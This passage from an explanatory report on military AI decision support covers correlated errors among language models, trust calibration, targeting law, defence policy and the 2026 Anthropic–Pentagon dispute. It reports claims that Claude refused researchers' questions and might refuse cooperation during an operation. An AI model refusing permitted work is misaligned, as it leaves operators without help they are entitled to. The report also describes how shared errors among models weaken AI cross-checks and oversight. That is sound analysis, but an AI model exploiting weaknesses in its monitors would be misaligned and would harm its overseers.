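| Changed context | Do today's conditions match those in training and testing? | A tool built for one dialect of Arabic analyses posts in another |
| Prediction | Does the forecast depend on physical laws or on human choices? | A staff trusts a forecast of an uprising as it would a missile's impact point |
| Unclear scope | Has anyone tested the system for this task and this kind of user? | A senior commander uses a report summariser meant for trained intelligence officers |
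| Irreducible uncertainty | Could any amount of data settle this? | A system claims to know the enemy's next move |
| Data quality | Do the data measure the thing itself? | Developers fill gaps with simulated political behaviour |
| Skewed data | What do the data leave out? | One busy sensor supplies most of the reports |
| Scarce data | How many comparable cases are there? | The enemy has hidden a rare weapon |
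| Language models | Could the model have invented its reasons? | The reasons match what the officer expected to hear |
| Human biases | Would the staff believe this if it contradicted their plan? | Officers notice only the evidence that supports them |
| Organisational biases | Has the headquarters cut people or time because the system is fast? | A smaller staff has to approve more targets |

Some of these questions are much easier to answer than others. A commander can see that it is snowing and can find out who tested the summariser. But she usually cannot tell which enemy units are missing from her data, because a well-hidden unit leaves no visible gap.

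Probasco and colleagues consider traditional intelligence analysis more valuable than AI where observations are scarce. They also report that few military models, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated. Planners still find unvalidated models helpful for structuring decisions and challenging assumptions. An unproven planning tool could likewise look for objections to a plan the staff has already written. A bad objection would waste only a few minutes, so this use is less risky than having the tool write a plan that could lose a battle.

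Their advice to commanders has five parts, all about people and organisations. A commander should decide when, where and in what circumstances her staff may use a system, and be ready to withdraw permission when conditions change. For example, the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a ship's gun for last-moment defence, can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and by a well-known protocol. Such limits fail if an officer forgets which mode the software is in, as happened in the F/A-18 shootdown.

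Operators should qualify through classroom study and practice, and those whose systems support lethal decisions should take tailored examinations. The Army's planned eight-hour Maven course is unlikely to meet that standard. Units should also be certified as a whole, because a qualified operator can still work in a headquarters with bad procedures. Probasco and colleagues want this assessment to be frequent or even continuous, with logs of the system's performance sent to data scientists and testers.

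The last two parts resemble existing military safety programmes. Each unit would have a Responsible AI officer, who would advise operators and report incidents, much as a weapons safety officer does. The armed forces would keep those reports in a central repository and publish some of them. The Patriot case supports the emphasis on training but suggests that records alone are not enough, because the Army did not act on what its exercises had shown.

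The framework does not specify how much conditions must change before a commander should withdraw permission, but she can sometimes calculate it. With the payoffs used earlier, staff should accept a system's answers unchecked only if it is right at least 86 per cent of the time. The corps's older launcher detector is wrong on half of snowy images and about 1 per cent of others, so its accuracy falls to 86 per cent when about 26 per cent of the images show snow. She could therefore order the staff to stop accepting unchecked labels once a quarter of the images are snowy.

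If staff can pick out the snowy images, they would do better to check those and accept the rest, whatever the proportion. An overall limit is useful for weaknesses that staff can measure across a whole day but cannot see in a single case. Neither method protects against a weakness that testers have not found.

### When several systems agree

Such limits are hard to write for a system that proposes something nobody expected. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) predict that advanced AI will devise better strategies than any human, and that the most creative ones will be the hardest to understand. They doubt that explanations can solve this, because explanations are hard to verify in battle.

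One of their examples is a move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, that expert players first took for a mistake. The other is Ulysses Grant's march on Vicksburg in 1863. General Sherman expected the plan to fail because it cut the army off from its supply lines, but he knew and trusted Grant, who went on to capture the city.

The Go example is weaker evidence than it seems for the forecast that AI will produce brilliant plans officers cannot understand. A Go program can play vast numbers of practice games with fixed rules and a definite winner, and nothing comparable exists for war. Even if the forecast is wrong, the proposal deserves attention because staffs already receive ordinary plans whose reasoning they cannot verify.

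Hill and Blair would trust a recommendation when several independently built systems reach it. Artillery units already do something similar, firing only when separately calculated solutions match within a tolerance. When the systems disagree, a human would investigate, because the conflict may reveal a hidden bias or an anomaly in the data. Hill and Blair compare this to adjusting fire, in which gunners correct their aim after seeing where the first shells land.

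The comparison has limits. Firing data have one right answer, set by physics, whereas two sound plans can be completely different, and somebody has to decide when two plans count as the same. Two crews' calculations can also match when both crews were given the wrong target location. An observer who watches a shell land can tell which way the gunners missed, but a commander cannot tell from a disagreement between two systems which one is wrong.

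Requiring consensus also makes it harder to use the brilliant plans that Hill and Blair hope for. If only one of five systems had proposed Grant's march, the other four would have agreed with Sherman. The disagreement would have gone to a human who, by Hill and Blair's argument, could not understand the plan. Agreement between systems is better suited to checking ordinary recommendations, and it is weaker evidence if the systems make the same mistakes.

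Suppose two detectors each decide whether a vehicle is a launcher, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases (10 per cent of 10 per cent).

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Detectors agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| The second repeats half of the first's errors | 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
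| The second repeats all of them | 10% | 100% | 10% |

When half the errors overlap, agreement still cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 5.6 per cent, but staff who assumed it was 1.2 per cent would be badly mistaken. The table also shows that the detectors agree more often as their errors overlap more, so staff who see constant agreement may grow more confident when they have less reason to be.

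### Do different models make different mistakes?

Language models from different companies share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average; random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

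The 60 per cent figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Multiplying it by the rate at which both are wrong gives the share of cases in which a cross-check misses an error. Suppose two models each err on 10 per cent of four-option questions, and both err on 5 per cent. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those shared errors, they agree on a wrong answer in 3 per cent of all cases. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, they would do so in about 0.3 per cent.

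Models had more errors in common if they came from the same company, shared a basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those factors. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on over 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which uses a different measure of similarity, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

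Greater capability can therefore make a cross-check less useful if the systems also share more of their errors. Suppose two older systems each err 10 per cent of the time and share 30 per cent of their errors, so both are wrong in 3 per cent of cases. Two newer systems each err only 5 per cent of the time but share 80 per cent of their errors, so both are wrong in 4 per cent of cases. Checking the newer systems against each other would miss more mistakes, even though each is more accurate than the older ones.

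Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* reports that votes among three models beat the average model on medical questions, but did not consistently beat the best of the three.

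Buying a second system from a different company may not make it a much better check on the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. Mixing leading commercial models with openly available ones gave the most independent information. In a small experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that using a checker from a different model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the original judge. A checker helped when its errors were measurably different from the judge's.

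Consensus can still work under some conditions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes a case for it with a simple model in which the right answer wins the vote if wrong answers are scattered, but a tempting mistake can win if wrong answers are concentrated on it.

None of these studies tested military plans, and their four-option questions are much simpler than a battle. But a force can measure the overlap in its own systems' errors by giving them the same 1,000 test cases and counting how many they both get wrong. It can also reduce this overlap by giving the systems different evidence. A radar detector and a program that analyses intercepted signals are less likely to make the same mistake than two language models that read the same report.

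### Learning from a track record

A commander who has worked with a system for months could rely on her experience of it, as Sherman relied on his experience of Grant. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 American adults learned from such experience more slowly than they should have. They did three tasks with the same simulated AI, which was right 30 per cent of the time when checking grammar, 60 per cent when planning trips and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

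Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, requires. Suppose an officer expects a system to be right 80 per cent of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as ten past cases. One error should lower her estimate to 8 in 11, or about 73 per cent. If she adjusted half as much, she would lower it only to about 76 per cent.

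Participants' impressions also carried over between tasks. When they finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated. Some carry-over may be sensible when the same developer built every function, but it is risky in a product like Maven, where an officer may come to trust the software for logistics and then use it for targets. A separate record for each function would help her judge how far to trust each one.

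Software might do this learning better than people. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, tested a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options and learns to favour those that have brought higher rewards in similar circumstances. Theirs takes the features of a case and the opinions of the human and the AI, estimates the best answer, and marks each opinion as one to trust or distrust.

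Researchers replayed data from three earlier studies of speed dating, defendants awaiting trial and the diagnosis of bowel lesions. In the medical data, doctors alone were right about 80 per cent of the time, doctors with AI advice 85 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent. The best of three bandit algorithms would have been right about 96 per cent of the time. Across the three datasets, the best algorithm raised the total reward by 10 to 38 per cent.

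These gains probably overstate what a staff could expect. A different algorithm performed best on each dataset, and one of the others would have been right on only about 75 per cent of the medical cases, worse than the doctors alone. Each video also appeared about 17 times with different doctors, so the algorithm may have partly learned the answers to particular videos. Nobody has yet tested whether people would follow its advice, because the experiment used only recorded decisions.

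The method also assumes that the algorithm learns immediately and accurately whether each decision was right, which Henrique and Santos acknowledge is often untrue. In war it may take days to learn what a strike hit. A staff that makes 100 decisions a day and waits ten days for results would make 1,000 decisions before the first correction arrived. It would also learn more about the targets it struck than about those it rejected. If a detector wrongly dismissed launchers, its errors could go unrecorded until one of the launchers fired.

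Even accurate feedback takes time to accumulate. Suppose a detector's error rate has risen from 6 to 14 per cent, and the staff learn the truth about 50 of its labels each week. If six or more errors in a week trigger an inquiry, the staff have about a 72 per cent chance of noticing the change in any one week. With ten confirmed labels a week, they would need five weeks to collect the same evidence. Exercises supply feedback much faster, but they can't show what the enemy has changed since.

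### Ten minutes at a bridge

Suppose a system recommends that a brigade commander send her reserve battalion across a northern bridge at once. It reports that an enemy column is moving south and estimates an 80 per cent chance that the far bank will stay undefended for two hours. She has 10 minutes to give an order, and the battalion needs 40 minutes to reach the river.

The commander's staff first ask whether she has authorised the system for this use. Her standing order permits it to detect vehicles and calculate routes, but requires a person to assess any forecast about enemy intentions. They also ask what has changed since the system's last test. The weather is clear and nobody has updated the software, so its vehicle labels should be about as reliable as usual.

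The staff then separate the parts of the recommendation they can check from the part they cannot. An engineer looks up the bridge's load limit, a drone operator confirms that the bridge is still standing, and the logistics officer checks the travel time. The intelligence officer looks for evidence of the column beyond what the system used and finds intercepted radio traffic from the same road.

A second planning system also recommends the crossing. The commander asks what data it was given and learns that it used the same satellite report as the first. The two systems were also wrong together in many of the brigade's exercises, so she gives their agreement little weight. The radio traffic is better evidence, though the enemy could be sending false signals.

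The remaining forecast is that the far bank will stay undefended. In exercises, the system made 20 such forecasts with about 80 per cent confidence, and 12 came true. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent, but 60 per cent is a better estimate than the system's 80. Suppose a successful crossing gains 1 point, having a battalion caught on the bridge loses 4, and staying put gains nothing. Crossing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent, so the commander should not order it yet.

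Waiting for certainty could also be a mistake. Probasco and colleagues mention Colin Powell's rule that a commander should decide with between 40 and 70 per cent of the information, because anyone who waits for more is likely to act too late. In this case, the commander can act without committing the battalion to the crossing. She orders it to drive to the near bank and keeps the drone over the road junction that the enemy would have to use to return. The battalion will cross only if the junction is still clear when it arrives, which someone can check by looking.

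A staff officer records the forecast, its stated confidence and when it expires before the ten minutes are up. The brigade will have its twenty-first result in two hours.

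## What do law and defence policy require?

Neither the law of war nor American or British defence policy contains a general rule that a military must prefer the more predictable or explainable system. The law requires people who plan an attack to do what they reasonably can to make sure the target is lawful. A system that nobody understands can make that harder, but so can an inaccurate one. Defence policies call for more understanding and testing than the law does, though the Pentagon has recently put more weight on speed.

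### The duty to verify targets

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be part of customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

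Which precautions the law requires depends largely on the word "feasible", which lawyers usually take to mean practicable or practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if the civilian harm it prevents outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. A state may skip a check whose drawbacks are too great, but most rules of war do not allow this weighing. For example, a state may not bomb a school on purpose because sparing it would have military drawbacks. There is still a minimum standard. If a method mistakes civilians for fighters extremely often and nobody corrects it, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids.

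Suppose a staff can classify targets by hand or with a faster AI system, and the manual method mistakes fewer civilians for fighters. Wolf treats the choice as a question of feasibility, so the law does not always require the slower method. The staff would have to weigh the lives it could save by classifying manually against the number of targets it could no longer process.

Wolf adds that AI will not necessarily make more such mistakes than people do. If it made fewer, the same duty would favour the AI, even if it were opaque. He also quotes a committee that advised the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The committee wrote that a commander must direct his forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. Its report is not a court judgment, but it suggests that refusing to use a capable system could also breach the duty.

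### Measuring mistakes

In Wolf's view, the first possible precaution is to measure how often the system wrongly labels civilians as targets. Without that number, nobody can tell how much a further precaution would achieve. Suppose an improvement would halve the errors but delay the system's use. If 200 of every 1,000 people the system nominates as targets are civilians, the improvement would spare 100 of them. If only 10 are civilians, it would spare 5, and the delay might not be feasible.

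Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for two quantities that can give very different impressions. If Lavender's reported 10 per cent error rate held for its whole list, the errors would amount to about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's 2.33 million residents. The smaller figure is misleading in the same way as Patriot's error rate per sortie. An officer deciding whether to approve a name on the list needs the 10 per cent figure.

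Systems like Lavender make such errors partly because they rely on *proxy features*, signs that tend to accompany membership of an armed group but do not make anyone a lawful target. Reported examples include changing phones every few months and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Each sign is weak evidence, but a person who shows many of them is more likely to be a member, so the commander has to decide how many are enough.

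In one of Wolf's examples, a person who shows every sign is 99 per cent likely to be a real target, but only half of all real targets show every sign. The table applies this example to 1,000 real targets and adds an invented, looser rule that finds 800 of them, but only 90 per cent of the people it lists are real targets.

| Rule | Real targets found | Real targets missed | Civilians wrongly listed |
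|---|---|---|---|
| All signs required | 500 | 500 | 5 |
| Most signs required | 800 | 200 | 89 |

The looser rule finds 300 more targets and wrongly lists 84 more civilians. The duty to verify requires the commander to weigh these numbers but does not set the threshold.

### Verifying what you cannot follow

According to Wolf, an officer can check a nomination by retracing the system's whole classification, or by looking at some of its data and asking whether the result seems right, which he calls a human plausibility test. He doubts that anyone could retrace the whole classification in the time a military operation allows. How many errors the plausibility test catches probably depends on the officer's time and training, and on how understandable the system is.

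The other way is to check the target against information the system has not used. The reported check that each of Lavender's targets was male is a weak check of this kind. A second sensor or a human source could reveal much more. The officer does not need to understand the software to do this, because she is verifying the target and not the system's reasoning.

A force would still have a legal duty to provide an explanation if it helped officers catch many more errors with little delay, because providing it would then be a feasible precaution. But explanations often fail to improve people's decisions, so the force would need evidence that this one did.

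The duty also covers locating the person or building after classifying them as a target. In 1999 NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for the building it intended to strike. Software that locates people can make the same kind of mistake, so a force that measured only classification errors would underestimate the danger to civilians.

### The position of the Red Cross

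The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, takes a stricter view. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which pairs its observations with a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC holds that humans must make the legal judgements about an attack, such as whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. They may use software to inform those judgements, but the ICRC considers that relying on a single system's output to decide whether a target is lawful "is unlikely to satisfy" the duty to assess all available information.

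The ICRC also wants users to be able to "understand and challenge" a system's outputs. It mainly means that they should know the system's capabilities and limits in the conditions of use, including its assumptions and biases. An officer could know these things without following a neural network's calculations, much as Wood's dog handler knows when a dog is unreliable. The ICRC recommends checking outputs against another source and leaving people enough time to deliberate. It notes that militaries already recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

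The ICRC says that rule-based software is more predictable and easier to explain than machine learning, but less useful for complex assessments whose variables nobody can specify in advance. It urges caution about machine learning in decisions to use force, especially tools that recommend actions or make predictions, but does not say that armed forces must choose rule-based software.

Its case for rule-based software rests partly on repeatability, but a trained classifier can also be repeatable, and repeatability did not help the Patriot crews. Its stronger point is that machine learning can fail in ways that testing does not reveal and an enemy can exploit. The ICRC's interpretations influence lawyers and governments but, unlike a treaty, do not bind states.

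### Does decision-support software need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A new missile clearly needs this review, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises a person needs it too.

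The argument for a narrow reading of the duty of legal review is that decision-support software does not itself injure anyone. It resembles a map or an intelligence report, and armed forces do not have lawyers review every map. If the duty covered everything that informs an attack, it could extend to spreadsheets and weather forecasts.

In a 2020 article that Wolf cites, the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued for reviewing AI decision-support systems. One argument for the broader reading is that "means or method" must cover more than weapons, or the treaty would not need the extra words. Software that nominates thousands of people for attack can also affect civilians more than a new type of shell does. A middle position would require a review of software that is part of a weapon system or central to selecting targets, but not of fuel-forecasting or translation tools.

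Even the broad reading would not create a duty to prefer predictable systems. A reviewer asks whether the law would forbid a system's use, not whether a more predictable one is available. She would still need some idea of how the system behaves, because she cannot judge whether unforeseeable effects would be lawful. Retraining complicates her task. The XVIII Airborne Corps adjusts its algorithms about every 90 days, so a review of one version may reveal little about the version in use a year later.

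### American and British policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons. Its January 2023 revision covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive also requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

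Some decision support falls within these rules, because a semi-autonomous weapon may include software that finds and prioritises targets for its operator. But a separate platform such as Maven, which sends an approved target to another system, appears to fall mostly outside them. A missile that targets an enemy launcher by itself therefore faces stricter rules than software that recommends the same target to an officer, even if the officer approves it after a few seconds.

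The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI are broader and also cover decision support. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability means relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and can audit its methods and data. Reliability means each system has well-defined uses and the department tests it for those uses. That standard would be hard for a general-purpose language model to meet, because its uses have no clear limits. An opaque classifier with one well-tested task could meet it, provided its developers documented how they built it.

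These principles are policy, so a later defence secretary can change or ignore them. The 2023 directive relies on them, but the strategy the Pentagon adopted in January 2026 has different priorities. It is unclear how much the principles still influence what the department buys.

Britain's equivalent, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and applies to AI across defence, including decision support. It implements principles that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022. Two of them require that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that the systems be demonstrably reliable. The ministry accepted that year that nobody can fully explain some machine-learning systems. For these, it asks that people be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy those accountable for the system. A British force could therefore choose an opaque detector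 over a simpler one if it had good evidence of how the opaque one performs.

### A strategy for speed

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a passage in which Hegseth tells commanders to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables" and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

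"Alignment" could mean that AI systems follow human goals, its technical sense, or that the department's offices agree with each other before they act. The surrounding sentences are about speed of learning and adoption, which fits either reading. Under the first reading, the strategy directs commanders to accept some risk of unwanted behaviour in order to field systems sooner. Under both, it favours speed, but it does not establish that a capable system should always be chosen over a predictable one. A predictable system may be quicker to field if it needs less testing.

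The strategy is department policy, so it cannot override the duty to verify targets under the law of war, but it could change how people carry out that duty. If a headquarters counts how many officers use a system but not how many errors they catch, officers will have more reason to use the system than to question it.

The Pentagon had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46. The office oversees tests of major systems in realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress. Hegseth argued that it duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but fewer people outside the services check whether those tests were adequate.

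AI systems need a lot of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector errs less than 1 per cent of the time, testers need about 300 independent cases with no errors. If they want that assurance for every combination of two kinds of terrain, two kinds of weather and two sensors, they need 2,400 cases. If engineers retrain the detector every 90 days and testers repeat the tests each time, they need nearly 10,000 cases a year. Testers could reuse some cases, but engineers might then tune the detector to pass the test.

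### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about what it means for a model to be reliable. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

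Amodei said publicly that frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. His objection to mass surveillance concerned civil liberties more than errors. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon answered that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how it operates.

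President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department made its formal determination on 3 March. Three days later its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

In court, the government argued that the Pentagon could not rely on Claude. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate the company's terms (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

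Anthropic feared that a model would make mistakes with no human to catch them, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to help. An officer notices a refusal and can turn to another tool if she has one, whereas a wrong label may look just like a correct one. But a refusal at the wrong moment can also be deadly. Testers could estimate how often a model would refuse by giving it thousands of realistic requests, and a restriction written into a contract is easier to foresee than one that emerges from training.

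Two federal courts, applying different laws, reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* describes the ruling against the label, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes the ruling that allowed it.

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
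|---|---|---|
| Law that the Pentagon had used | A military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Was the Pentagon's action lawful? | No, it was retaliation for criticism | Yes, by two votes to one |
| View of the risk | Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might restrict Claude's military functions |

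Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models already installed in national security systems. That weakens the fear that the company could disable one during a battle, though a later version might still contain new restrictions. The appeals court asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable, not whether Claude was in fact unreliable, and Steptoe notes that it resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court's ruling is therefore weak evidence about how the model would behave.

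Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to choose a predictable model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whichever vendor it likes, and the appeals court allowed it to exclude a model that it feared would refuse orders. The Pentagon can still buy a different model that is just as opaque.

The dispute may also involve decision support more directly than the two prohibited uses suggest. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, claimed in a television interview on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Air Force's DASH trials covered this kind of work, in which people approve the plans. Michael was speaking as a party to the dispute, and his description is broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. He also said that the Pentagon was not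 using Claude for war activities, although its forces had used the model during the war with Iran.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). By early December, no decision had been reported. Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies may still use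 it.

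## What are the arguments for and against preferring the predictable system?

The law largely leaves open the choice between a capable system and a predictable one, so armed forces must decide on moral and strategic grounds. The arguments for predictability mainly concern blame, rare disasters and enemy deception, while those for capability mainly concern lives saved and the danger of falling behind.

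### Who answers for a mistake?

People usually blame a commander only for harm she could have foreseen. If she cannot tell when a system will fail, she cannot fairly be held responsible for its failures, and nobody may be to blame for a civilian's death. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) describes the underlying demand as AI that does what we expect, for intelligible reasons. An article in Responsible Statecraft adds that the laws of war assume an attacker can state the facts that made her think the target was lawful. An attacker who relied only on a network's score of 0.93 could hardly do so.

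Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, thinks that responsibility shifts rather than disappears. A commander who uses an approved system as instructed knows little about a surprising recommendation except how reliable the system is in general, and establishing that reliability was other people's job. Most of the blame for a bad result would therefore fall on the institutions that authorised and regulate the system, and commanders would also lose the credit for victories.

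Simpson also shows that a human's approval can be worthless as a sign of responsibility. He imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots, which gives her five milliseconds per target. Blaming her for a mistake would be exploitative, because it would protect the institution that put her in that position.

Others agree that institutions can close the accountability gap. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) blames any such gap on deliberate or negligent institutional choices. It warns that confidence scores and validation procedures can become a "moral car wash" for leaders who want to avoid responsibility for the violence they order. Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. Santoro's *Designing Lethal Decisions* (2026), an article for West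 Point's Modern War Institute, proposes extending these distinctions to engineers and procurement officers.

This answer depends on the institutions doing their work. The Department of War strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. If the commander is excused because testers approved the system, and the testers are excused because the board waived their tests, nobody is accountable. The argument from blame is a good reason for someone to be able to foresee a system's failures, but that person need not be the commander. She can still state a factual basis for an attack if she has evidence from outside the system, such as a drone image of the launch rail.

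### Rare disasters and repeated faults

A system that makes fewer mistakes can kill more people if a few of its mistakes are much deadlier. Suppose an older system causes 20 wrongful strikes in 1,000, each killing two civilians, for a total of 40 deaths. A newer system causes 10, but one hits a crowded hospital and kills 100 people. The other nine kill two people each, bringing the total to 118.

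This is a sound objection to counting errors but a weaker one to capability, since a supporter of capable systems can count deaths instead and reject the newer one for the same reason. However, testers may never see the hospital strike. If such a disaster happens once in 1,000 cases, a test of 300 cases has a 74 per cent chance of containing none, and testers would need about 3,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. A commander who stays with a system whose failures she understands protects herself against what the test could not reveal. But she has to be right that she understands them, and written rules don't guarantee this. Patriot killed three friendly airmen even though engineers had written down its rules.

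Faults can also spread. Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* records the worry that AI could outgrow institutions' ability to govern it, so that its vulnerabilities grow along with it. If 40 headquarters share a detector that mistakes a certain fuel truck for a launcher, and each headquarters sees five of these trucks a day, the detector will produce 2,000 wrong labels in ten days. Forty analysts working independently would make more varied mistakes, and some would notice the others' errors.

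On the other hand, one software correction can fix an error at all 40 headquarters overnight, while 40 staffs would each need retraining. A fixed rule repeats its mistakes just as a neural network does. The repetition therefore comes from using one system everywhere, and opacity makes it worse only by delaying discovery of the mistake. How quickly wrong labels get reported to the developers may matter more than which kind of software produced them.

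### What can an enemy exploit?

A test score measures how a system performs on a sample of cases, but in war the enemy chooses many of the cases. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of launchers in tests, all of them under one kind of netting. If the enemy discovers this and puts that netting over every launcher, the detector will miss them all. The ICRC raises this danger for machine learning in general. A commander who knows about the netting can send analysts or another sensor to check, but otherwise will think there are no launchers.

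Supporters of capability can reply that an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour too. If he learns that a detector fails in snow, he will move his launchers when it snows. Simpson argues that much of AI's military advantage will come from "unpredictable brilliance", plans that look wrong to experts but turn out to be decisive. The Go program AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its celebrated move 37. In simulated dogfights, an AI pilot beat a human 5–0 and strongly favoured head-on gunshots, which human pilots avoid because they are dangerous.

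However, a plan can surprise the enemy without surprising the commander. If a convoy has two possible roads and always takes the northern one, the enemy will always know where to ambush it. If the commander chooses the road by coin toss each morning, the enemy will wait on the wrong road half the time, but she will still know which road her convoy is on. The need to surprise an enemy is therefore no reason to accept a system that surprises its own users.

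Simpson's harder case is a good plan that no human could have recognised as good. He argues that if an AI's plan would better achieve the objective and reduce risk to soldiers and civilians, and the military knows this, the commander has a duty to follow it. But this is very hard to know. Simpson notes that nobody can compare two plans even afterwards, because the commander carried out only one. She would have to trust the system's record, which comes from exercises against stand-ins for the enemy. The duty is easier to apply to a detector, because people can check its labels.

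She would also need to know what the system is built to optimise. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would select a move with a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over one with an 89 per cent chance of a large win. The margin hardly matters in Go, but a narrow victory in war could mean losing most of a brigade.

### The victims of caution

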